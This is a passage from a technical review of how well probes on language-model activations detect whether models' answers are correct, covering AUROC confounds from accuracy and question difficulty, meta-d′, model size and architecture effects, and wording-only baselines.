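Higher accuracy can also raise AUROC, particularly on multiple-choice questions. Grimbly found that AUROC rose with accuracy across 287 combinations of model and language. Lucky guesses could explain part of this. The largest Qwen 2.5 model Grimbly tested, with 32 billion parameters, answered 82% of the English questions correctly and 39% of the African ones. If it knew some answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, about half of its right answers in the African languages would be lucky guesses. No signal can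 distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one in advance, so even a signal that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would reach an AUROC of only 0.74 in the African languages, compared with 0.96 in English.

Lucky guesses are rarer when a model has to write its own answer, and Cacioli found no such rise on open-ended questions. Of the four models, the least accurate on TriviaQA had the highest AUROC for its answer probabilities (0.847), and the most accurate had the lowest (0.760). On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, a model's accuracy rank did not predict its AUROC rank. So no single correction for accuracy would work for every kind of question.

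Even two models with the same accuracy can get different questions wrong, and this can change a probe's AUROC. Suppose two models each answer 70% of an equal mix of geography and sports questions correctly, and a probe detects only which subject a question is about. The first model gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of sports questions right, so the probe's AUROC is 0.74. The second gets 70% right in both subjects, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5.

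Movahhedrad and colleagues found that the mix of tasks can reverse a comparison even within one model. They scored 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B with 35 measures of uncertainty. In 66 comparisons, one measure had the higher AUROC on each of four tasks but the lower on some mixture of them. This can happen because AUROC on a mixture also compares right answers from one task with wrong answers from another.

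### How many errors the comparison contains

The Gemma and Qwen experiment included thousands of questions, but some of its results depend on far fewer answers. Gemma made 1,764 errors and changed 856 of those answers when given another chance, while Qwen made 1,452 errors and changed 741. The probes' AUROCs for predicting which changes would succeed, 0.614 in Gemma and 0.679 in Qwen, are based only on the changed answers.

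The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error (SE) of an AUROC, written here as A, from the number of positive cases (n₁) and negative cases (n₂):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

About a third of Gemma's changed answers became correct (roughly 285 of 856), compared with 27.4% of Qwen's (roughly 203 of 741). The standard errors are 0.021 for Gemma and 0.023 for Qwen, which gives 0.031 for the difference. The gap of 0.065 is therefore about two standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.00 to 0.13.

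The gap is weak evidence that the signal is stronger in Qwen. The formula treats each probe as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training the probes on different questions. A reader could also pick out several gaps from the results, and the largest will sometimes reach two standard errors by chance.

The AUROC for predicting which errors the model will flag was 0.958 in Gemma and 0.917 in Qwen, a gap of more than four standard errors. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in the errors or in the amount of training data could explain it. For the verdicts themselves, the gap in d′ is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.08, while the gap in the criterion is more than ten standard errors.

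More accurate models have to be tested on more questions to reach the same precision, because they give fewer wrong answers. Gemma produced a changed wrong answer for 12% of its questions and Qwen for 21%. Collecting 3,000 such answers would take about 25,000 questions for Gemma and 14,000 for Qwen.

The number of errors also depends on how researchers grade the answers. In earlier versions of Cacioli's paper, an automatic grader often rejected a right answer if it was part of a longer sentence. It marked 53% of one model's right answers as wrong, and 26% of another's. Correcting the grading raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. The earlier versions had reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. After the correction, this pattern weakened on TriviaQA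 and disappeared on Natural Questions.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that grading mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5 if they are unrelated to the score being tested. Mistral's AUROC was too high before the correction, so the mistakes in its grades must have been related to its confidence. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's grades for the first answers agreed with exact text matching 93.2% of the time. Many of the disagreements may be correct answers worded differently, but the 6.8% disagreement rate is large compared with Gemma's error rate of 24.5%.

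### Matching the questions or the answers

The simplest remedy is to give both models the same questions and keep only those that both get right or both get wrong, so that their accuracy is equal. Yang and colleagues use this as one of three ways to compare calibration. Their comparisons typically kept 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%. In the example with 100 questions, this method would remove the 20 that only the stronger model answered correctly. The AUROC would then be 1 for both models, as it should be for identical signals.

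Questions that both models miss are especially useful, because higher confidence on them is higher confidence in a mistake. But the two models may give different wrong answers, and one may be easier to recognise as wrong. Removing the questions on which the models disagree also hides any difference in how well each model evaluates its answers to them.

A second method from Yang and colleagues keeps every question and changes how much each answer counts. To compare Gemma with Qwen at Qwen's accuracy, the weights for Gemma's answers would be:

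- right answers: 0.585 / 0.755 = 0.77
- wrong answers: 0.415 / 0.245 = 1.69

With these weights, the accuracy of Gemma's verdicts falls from 82% to 70%, below Qwen's 76%. The ranking reverses because Gemma tends not to label answers "incorrect", which lowers its accuracy more when errors are more common. Yang and colleagues often saw such reversals in calibration. When they compared a smaller and a larger model from the same family, controlling for accuracy reversed between 0% and 53% of the comparisons, depending on the measure and the method.

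Reweighting corrects accuracy, precision and calibration scores for the share of errors, but it leaves AUROC and d′ unchanged because all right answers share one weight and all wrong answers share another. Using a balanced subset, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers chosen at random, doesn't systematically change AUROC or d′ either. It also discards data, keeping at most 3,528 of Gemma's 7,227 answers. Neither method changes how hard the errors are to detect.

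Yang and colleagues pool both models' answers and have each model rate all of them, which removes differences between the answers being judged. This also shows whether a model favours its own answers. However, it tests how well a model evaluates answers in general, which may differ from how well it notices its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic and recommend reweighting as the default.

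Matching questions by difficulty comes closest to addressing the changing mix of errors, but the result depends on how the matching is done. Grimbly rated each English question by how often 5,226 other models got it wrong. Keeping only the hardest English questions, until English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages, brought the AUROC gap close to zero. But comparing the languages within ten bands of equal English difficulty left 54% to 91% of the gap, depending on the difficulty score and the weighting.

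These results are compatible. The first method compares all the answers in African languages with English answers to the questions on which confidence is least informative, so it can hide a real weakness. The second keeps the full range of questions, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages in almost every band. Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from questions that are harder in those languages, and recommends reporting both the raw and the adjusted gap.

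The same problem would arise when comparing two models in one language. A question that is hard for most models may be easy for a particular one, so difficulty ratings from other models only partly equalise the task.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Researchers who study human metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking) measure how well a person's confidence tracks whether they are right, taking into account how well they do the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this approach to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. Each model chose between two answers, for example whether a sentence was positive or negative, and then rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

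Here d′ describes the task itself, that is, how well the model tells positive sentences from negative ones. This differs from the d′ of Gemma and Qwen, which describes how well they tell their own right answers from wrong ones. An ideal observer, who bases confidence on all the evidence behind the choice, would separate right answers from wrong ones by an amount that depends on the task d′. Meta-d′ is the task d′ that such an observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. The M-ratio compares the two:

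M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) of 0.75. A second model with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 has less informative confidence but a higher M-ratio, 0.9, because it uses a larger share of the evidence available to it.

The M-ratios of the three models ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90 across three tasks. The AUROC of their confidence largely followed how easy the task was, and its correlation with d′ was 0.9. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC when telling spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek had when judging sentiment. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to illustrate the problem. When they compared different models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed.

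According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), an M-ratio above 1 means that confidence includes information beyond the evidence behind the choice. The second-order account of Gemma and Qwen predicts this. Researchers could test the prediction by giving a model two-option questions and calculating the M-ratio from a probe's score instead of the model's stated confidence. They would have to interpret the result cautiously, because recent work on people has found that the M-ratio is not completely independent of task performance or bias.

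The M-ratio does not suit open-ended trivia questions, because the model does not choose between two fixed options, so the task d′ is undefined. Some researchers have treated "right" and "wrong" as the two options. Cacioli did this in an earlier version of the paper, but abandoned it after realising that d′ and meta-d′ came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the M-ratio close to 1. The small remaining differences between models almost perfectly followed the difference in spread between right and wrong answers.

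Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory, the proportion by which confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The measure is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it reveals exactly which answers are right. For the four models on TriviaQA, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, and the models ranked in the same order as they did by AUROC.

This measure works for any kind of question, but it is still affected by accuracy and bias. For the Y/N verdicts in the Gemma and Qwen experiment, it is 0.15 for Gemma and 0.21 for Qwen, although their d′ values are nearly equal. Gemma labels 91% of its answers "correct", so its verdicts convey less information.

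## Model size, architecture and training

Comparing models from one family removes some of these difficulties, because they differ mainly in size. The larger models still answer more questions correctly, though. If the ability to evaluate answers develops with size, probes should work better in the larger models.

### Small differences between sizes

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters. The models paused partway through maths problems to generate a question about their own reasoning. A small neural network used the final-layer activations from before and after that question to predict how often the model would go on to reach the right answer.

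Luo and colleagues report that the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.157 in the smallest model to 0.121 in the largest. However, the detailed results in their appendix show no clear trend with size, with scores of 0.197 for the 1.7B model, 0.209 for the 4B and 0.195 for the 14B. Even the reported fall would be weak evidence that larger models have better internal signals of correctness, since Brier scores tend to improve when a model answers more questions correctly.

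Their other measures give conflicting results on size. The rank correlation between the probe's score and correctness was highest for the largest model, at 0.331, compared with 0.247 for the smallest and 0.237 for the middle one. But on validation data the probe explained 80% of the variation in the two smaller models and only 55% in the largest, for which it also had the fewest examples.

The survey by Cho and colleagues includes three families with more than one size. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.84 for the next two sizes. Qwen2 scored 0.91 at 1.5B and 0.94 at 7B, and the Llama models scored 0.93 at 1B, 0.97 at 3B and 0.92 at 8B. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.04, so most of these differences could be noise.

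*Grad Detect* (2026) found a more regular pattern using a detector based on gradients instead of activations. Gradients describe how a small change to each of the model's weights would change its output. Detection accuracy rose slightly with size in every family tested, from 71–75% in models with about 1 billion parameters to 74–78% in those with 7 to 12 billion.

Size seems to matter least when the model can check a claim against a text in its prompt. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to find statements in summaries, conversations and restaurant descriptions that the supplied text did not support. They found no statistically significant difference between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 13B had written the responses, so neither model was processing its own output.

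*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) used the activations of seven models to detect hallucinations in other models' text. The largest model had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the seven AUROCs differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. AUROC rose from 0.814 to 0.837 between the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, but fell from 0.824 to 0.819 between the 3B and 8B Llama 3 models.

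### Truth probes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The clearest effect of size comes from a test of general knowledge in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families to tell true statements from false ones. A typical true statement was "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and the false version ended with "United States Marine Corps" instead. The statements were the same for all models, and the training sets contained up to a million labels.

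Wu and Wei measured each probe by its error, which is 1 minus its AUROC. In Qwen 2.5, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, and the seven sizes lay close to a power law:

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. The other families also improved with size, but at different rates:

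| Family | Sizes tested | Error after doubling the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 | × 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | × 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | × 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | × 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | × 0.93 |

If these trends continued, a Qwen 3.5 model would have to be about 6 times as large to halve the error, and a Ministral 3 model about 750 times as large. The evidence for a power law is much stronger in Qwen 2.5 than in OLMo 3, which has only two data points, because a power law can fit any two points perfectly.

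The amount of training data also affects how large the benefit of size appears. For a probe that reads every layer and every token, Wu and Wei fitted this formula to the Qwen 2.5 results, with D as the number of labels and E(N) as the error from the power law:

error = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing, and it falls towards E(N) as labels accumulate. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.56 for the 0.5B model and 0.82 for the 72B model with 1,000 labels, and 0.82 and 0.94 with a million. The gap shrinks by more than half because the smaller model's probe needs many more labels to reach its best score. A probe that reads only the last token needs fewer labels, but an experiment with a few hundred labelled answers may still exaggerate the effect of model size.

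These probes detect whether supplied statements are true, so they may improve with model size simply because larger models have learned more facts. A model that never learned where Bruce Darnell served has no basis for judging whether he was in the Army or the Marines. Extra knowledge has a less predictable effect when the probe is applied to a model's own answers, because it also removes the easier errors. Wu and Wei's results therefore do not show that a larger model is better at detecting the mistakes it still makes.

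### Measuring what confidence leaves out

The strongest evidence that some models lack a useful internal signal comes from a 2026 study of 26 language models. Its target is how well a model predicts each token of ordinary text, rather than whether it answers questions correctly. A model's loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The study measures whether a probe can predict this loss better than the model's output confidence does:

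1. The model reads Wikipedia text. At each token, the experiment records the activations, the loss on the next token, the highest probability the model gave to any token, and the norm (overall length) of the activation vector.
2. A regression predicts the loss from that highest probability and the norm. Each token then gets a label for whether its loss was above or below the prediction.
3. A linear probe learns to predict these labels from the activations at one layer.
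4. On new text, the study calculates the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing what confidence and the norm explain about each.

Suppose a model twice gives its top-ranked next token a probability of 60%. The first time, the text continues with that token, so the loss is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. The second time, the text continues with a token to which the model gave 5%, so the loss is 3.00. The model's confidence was the same both times, so a probe can distinguish the two cases only by using information other than that confidence.

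The result of the last step is called a partial correlation. With confidence as the only control, the formula is:

partial r = (r_SL − r_SC × r_LC) / √[(1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_LC²)]

If the probe's score and the loss have a correlation of 0.50, and each has a correlation of −0.60 with confidence, their partial correlation controlling for confidence is (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22. Confidence accounts for more than half of the original correlation.

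The reduction was similar in the real models, where controlling for confidence and the norm removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation across 14 models (range 43.8% to 75.8%). A probe tested without these controls can therefore look strong even when most of its signal is already available from the output probabilities.

### The Pythia models

The study's most controlled comparison uses Pythia, a suite of models that share training text, a tokeniser and a general training method. The models differ in size and shape, including the numbers of layers and attention heads (the parallel units that move information between tokens within a layer).

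| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads | Vector length | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from training text | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
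| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

All three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, while the other six score 0.21 to 0.38. Size can't explain this gap, because the 1B model scores more than twice as high as both the 410M and 1.4B models. The choice of probe layer doesn't explain it either, because no layer in the low-scoring models came close to the other group's scores.

A more flexible probe, a two-layer neural network, raised the score on separate test text from 0.126 to 0.139 in the 410M model and from 0.129 to 0.172 in the 1.4B model. The second gain is large enough to bring the 1.4B model close to Gemma 3 1B, which scored 0.174 on the same test with a linear probe and which the study counts among the models that keep the signal.

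### How the signal changes during training

Saved copies of the 1B and 1.4B models show when their scores diverged. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Training step | 1B correlation | 1B perplexity | 1.4B correlation | 1.4B perplexity |
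|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,425 | 0.297 | 1,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139 | 0.314 | 136 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 41.0 | 0.254 | 40.3 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Both models have a strong signal early in training and lose much of it by step 16,000. The signal then recovers in the 1B model but ends near its lowest point in the 1.4B model, even though the 1.4B model has become the better predictor of text. A model with 24 layers and 16 heads can therefore form this signal, but better text prediction does not guarantee that the signal will last.

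The study concludes that the model's shape determines whether training preserves or erases the signal, but the signal also fluctuated during training. At step 64,000, the 1.4B model's score was back at 0.214, about as high as the finished 2.8B model's. If training had stopped there, the 1.4B model would have counted as one that keeps the signal. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the probe training with different random seeds, so the fluctuations probably reflect changes in the model. A single score from the end of training may therefore be a poor summary of the signal.

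The earliest scores also raise doubts about what the probe measures. At step 256, both models have a perplexity above 1,400. They have learned little beyond which tokens are common and could not answer a trivia question, yet both score higher than they do at the end of training. At that stage, the probe is unlikely to be detecting a model's evaluation of its own knowledge.

### The same measure in other families

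The study also compares models trained by different companies. This comparison is observational because the differences between the models were not controlled. Qwen 2.5 models score between 0.21 and 0.28 at all six sizes from 0.5B to 32B, with no clear trend by size. Four GPT-2 models all score between 0.288 and 0.296.

The pattern is different in the Llama models. Llama 3.2 1B scores 0.286, but Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B score only 0.091 and 0.093. At 3 billion parameters, the Qwen model scores 0.263, which is 2.9 times the Llama model's score. The lowest of seven runs of the Qwen probe, at 0.225, was still higher than the highest Llama run, at 0.102.

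Qwen 2.5 is also one of the families in which Wu and Wei found that truth probes improve steadily with size. Size can have a large effect on one measure and none on another within the same family. This is plausible if larger models encode more facts but more of that information is also reflected in their output probabilities, whose contribution the partial correlation removes.

The number of layers and heads cannot by itself explain the low scores. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but Mistral scores 0.313 and Llama scores 0.093. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and 16 heads, like the low-scoring Pythia models, but scores 0.290. If these dimensions affect the score, their effect must depend on how the model was trained.

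The comparison between Mistral and Llama does not isolate the effect of the training recipe either. The two models were trained on different data and split text into tokens differently, so their losses are measured over different units. Tokenisation alone cannot explain Llama's drop, because the 1B and 3B models split text in the same way. But those two models also differ in number of layers, number of heads and vector length, and the 8B model belongs to an earlier release.

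### How far the evidence supports an effect of architecture

Within Pythia, the number of layers and the number of heads change together. No other Pythia size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so either number could matter, or only the combination, or something else these runs share. To find out, someone would have to train one model with 24 layers and a different number of heads, and another with 16 heads and a different number of layers.

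The suite is also small, with only eight model sizes. The study reports a p-value of 0.036 because only one of the 28 possible pairs of sizes consists of the two lowest-scoring ones. This calculation is right if the researchers suspected the 24-layer, 16-head shape in advance. If they noticed it after seeing the scores, the p-value should instead be the probability that the two lowest-scoring sizes share any shape by chance. Two pairs have matching layer and head counts (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B), so that probability is 2 in 28, or 7%.

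The second 1.4B run, trained on a different version of the text, reached almost the same score, so the low score was probably not an accident of one run. But the study has only one run for most of the other sizes, and it is unclear how much their scores would change with retraining.

A low score also does not prove that the information is absent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with C4, a collection of text from the web, new probes trained on C4 failed in most models, including some that had done well on Wikipedia. Qwen 2.5 7B scored −0.029 and Mistral 7B scored −0.010. Yet when the researchers applied the Wikipedia probes to C4 without retraining, those models scored 0.191 and 0.155. The signal was present in the C4 activations, but the probes trained on C4 did not detect it. Llama 3B did poorly with both probes, so there is no sign of a hidden signal in that model, though both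 probes could have missed one.

The scores also depend on the choice of controls. Adding the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, as a control lowers Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 0.240 to 0.103, close to Llama's usual score. A stricter test, which also removed everything that a trained network could predict from the final layer, still supports the study's grouping. The partial correlation in that test was 0.09 to 0.17 in the six higher-scoring Pythia models and −0.01 to 0.04 in the others.

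The practical differences are smaller than the correlations suggest. In the study, the probe and low confidence each flagged 20% of all tokens. The high-loss tokens that only the probe flagged made up 13.0% of all high-loss tokens in Qwen 2.5 7B, 11.6% in Llama 3.2 3B and 14.9% in GPT-2. In GPT-2, a random score in place of the probe would have reached 13.0%.

### Why Llama 3.2 3B can fail one test and pass another

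Llama 3.2 3B has one of the lowest scores in this study, but Cho and colleagues' correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 in that model, the highest in their survey. The results are compatible because the two probes predict different things.

Cho and colleagues' probe predicts whether a complete answer is right. The other probe uses part of a Wikipedia article to predict the model's loss on a token that the model has not yet seen. Much of that loss is unrelated to factual mistakes. After "The town has a", an article might continue with "small", "large" or "population", and a model that can accurately answer questions about the town can still give a low probability to the word the writer chose.

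Most tokens in an article also don't complete a factual claim. Suppose one token in a hundred does, and a model's activations show perfectly whether each of those claims is true. A correlation across all the tokens would barely reflect this signal. The partial correlation can therefore be near zero even when a model's activations show very accurately whether its answers are correct.

The studies also differ in whether they controlled for confidence. Controlling for it removed 64% of the original correlation in Llama 3.2 3B, which implies a correlation of about 0.25 before the adjustment. Cho and colleagues did not remove confidence from their main probe scores, but this probably isn't the main reason for the 0.97, since they found that output probabilities were a poor guide to correctness on TruthfulQA.

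The measures also disagree in the opposite direction, as three models that score well on the partial correlation did little better than guessing on TruthfulQA. The study tested whether its Wikipedia probes could detect confidently wrong answers from these models, and the AUROCs were 0.499 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.568 for Mistral 7B and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini. Cho and colleagues' probe for Mistral 7B reached 0.92 on the same set of questions, but it was trained on TruthfulQA itself and judged answers supplied to the model.

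Llama's correctness score is high for answers it writes itself, as well as for those a dataset supplies. Kazei's probes predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly in its own words, and they carried over to new datasets better than the probes for Gemma or Qwen did. The Wikipedia results are not a good reason to conclude that this model lacks a self-evaluative representation.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking Llama 3.2 1B and 3B the same questions, labelling each model's own answers as correct or incorrect, and training a new correctness probe on each model. They could then control for output confidence as in the Wikipedia study. If the 3B model's score still fell far below the 1B model's, this would be evidence that the 3B model had lost information about its own correctness.

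### Instruction tuning and training for self-evaluation

Companies usually release a base model, trained to predict text, and a version with instruction tuning. The partial correlation is similar in most of the pairs that the study compares:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.265 |
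| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.237 |

The exception is Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose score is also unusually sensitive to the amount of data used to train the probe. The base version scored about 0.15 with up to 450 training examples per activation dimension, and 0.248 with 1,000. The study used 600 examples per dimension for this model and 350 for most others. Some of the apparent gain from instruction tuning may therefore arise because the tuned model's signal is easier to learn from limited data.

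Each pair starts from the same base model, so this comparison isolates the effect of instruction tuning much better than a comparison between families would. It suggests that instruction tuning does not create or destroy the token-loss signal. But tuning changes how models answer questions, so it could still affect information about whether those answers are right.

Training a model to evaluate its own answers can have a clearer effect. *HARISSA* (2026) fine-tuned a model to predict, from its activations after an answer, whether the answer was right, then used probes to decide when to use a different model for a query. Without the fine-tuning, and with the probes retrained on the original model's activations, the system was less accurate by 2.5 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 5.5 points on MedMCQA, another medical set.

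The fine-tuning barely changed the model's answers, so most of the benefit came from identifying more accurately which answers to trust. Two models with the same size, architecture and accuracy could therefore differ in how well a probe detects their errors if only one developer trained for it.

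## Whether the probes read self-evaluation or something simpler

A probe can predict which answers are right by detecting only how hard each question is, without detecting any evaluation by the model. If the same questions are hard for every model, such a probe will work across families and sizes, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a sign that all these models evaluate their own answers.

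Shared difficulty can produce quite a high AUROC. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly, with both right on 60%, both wrong on 20%, and each right alone on 10%. Predicting the first model's results only from whether the second model was right would then give an AUROC of 0.76. The trivia forecasts by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which used the model's own activations, scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

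A probe might also detect something simpler than self-evaluation, such as the wording of a question or answer, the confidence that the model's output already shows, or whether the model is drawing on something it learned in training. All of these signals would replicate across models too, so ruling them out requires controls designed for each one rather than tests on more models.

### Comparing a model's activations with another model's

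Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for shared difficulty by checking whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's do. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and took activations from the last token of the question, before any answer. To predict Llama's success, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on Gemma's and Qwen's activations for the same questions. They also trained one on an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions. All of these probes were trained on whether Llama answered correctly, so none was trained on one model and then applied to another.

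The table gives the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and MATH and GSM1K test mathematics.

| Model and questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Llama, all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
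| Qwen, all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Gemma, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama, disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen, disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

Across all questions, the result is close to a tie. Gemma's own probe has a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness. Its lead may come from generally richer activations.

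The tie is hard to interpret, because pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Even if Gemma has real information about its own success, that information would also predict Llama's success on most questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes, without retraining them, on the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions, each model's own probe now had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant. On mathematics, neither probe consistently led, as before.

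This is good evidence that activations contain a little information specific to the model. The published differences and percentages imply that the probe on Gemma's own activations scored about 0.75 on all the TriviaQA questions and about 0.53 on the disagreements. Across the nine factual comparisons, the models' own probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on disagreements. These scores are averaged over layers, including early ones with little signal, and questions on which two similar models disagree are probably hard to predict from any activations. Even so, most of what these probes detect seems to be common to the models.

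Part of the lead may also arise because the outside probes are at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations contain information about Gemma's own success, that information is misleading about Llama's success on every question that only one of the two models answers correctly. The lead would then overstate how much Llama's activations reveal about Llama, although at least one model's activations would still have to contain model-specific information.

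The lead was near zero in early layers, became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the probed layers, and then grew with depth. A further test added Qwen3 32B and used each model's best layer instead of the average. In that test, the original three models had leads of 0.030 to 0.081 on factual disagreements. Averaged over layers, the 32B model had a lead of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka.

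The GSM1K results are less stable. Each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions, and with Qwen3 32B available as an outside source, the deficits of the other three models grew to between 0.09 and 0.17. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a mathematical problem, which any model can read, determines whether a model will solve it. But their probes stop at the end of the question, so they do not test whether a model evaluates its working later, where Zhang and colleagues found a clear signal.

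### Surface wording

Information specific to one model could still be quite simple. Llama may have been trained on more text about one singer and Gemma on more about another, so that each model's activations reflect which names were common in its training data. To test this, Ashuach and colleagues kept only the names and nouns from each question, put them in a sentence such as "This text discusses [Concept A] and [Concept B]", and trained probes on the resulting activations.

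Probes given the stripped questions kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on Mintaka, and 74% to 76% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. If the original AUROC were 0.80, keeping 75% of its advantage over the 0.5 expected from guessing would give 0.725. On GSM1K, AUROC fell to about 0.49, presumably because words like "savings account" reveal little about how many steps a problem needs. For factual questions, much of the signal is present once the model has processed the names, before it has processed what is being asked about them.

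Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, went further and removed the language model altogether. Garg trained simple classifiers on short sequences of characters and words from the input, using the same training examples as published probes. Their score is a floor, since a probe that does no better shows nothing beyond the wording. Garg then measures how far a probe gets from the floor to the ceiling, the best score possible:

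recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One published study trained probes on Llama 2 models to tell true statements from false ones. The floor was near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, for most of its 11 datasets. It was 46% for statements about cities, 53% for statements about companies and 62% for a collection of common claims. But the floor was 99% for statements that one number is larger than another and 97% for statements that one is smaller. A classifier can learn, without comparing any numbers, that statements beginning "Ninety-two is larger than" are usually true, so the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on either dataset is almost no evidence that it detects truth.

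Tests on a different dataset are more informative, because cues from the training data may no longer help. The published probes trained on the two number datasets classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the text classifier scored 49%. With a ceiling of 100%, the recovered share is 0.48 / 0.51, or 94%. Wording cannot account for this result, so these models contain information about truth that the probes can detect.

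A text cue that goes with true statements in one dataset can also go with false ones in another. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama did almost as badly, with 7% right, while the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55%. But the 70B model did worse when probes trained on statements about cities were applied to negated ones, with "not" inserted. Its probe scored 37%, compared with 75% for the 13B model's. The two models share a design and differ in size, so a researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that size helps or that it hurts, depending on the test.

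Replication across models should be compared with a wording-only baseline, because a probe can replicate by detecting cues in the text. When researchers give 11 models the same answers, any cue in those answers is present for every model, so a probe that detects only the cue can replicate across all of them. When models write their own answers, the cues can differ, but the questions still contain the same names and topics.

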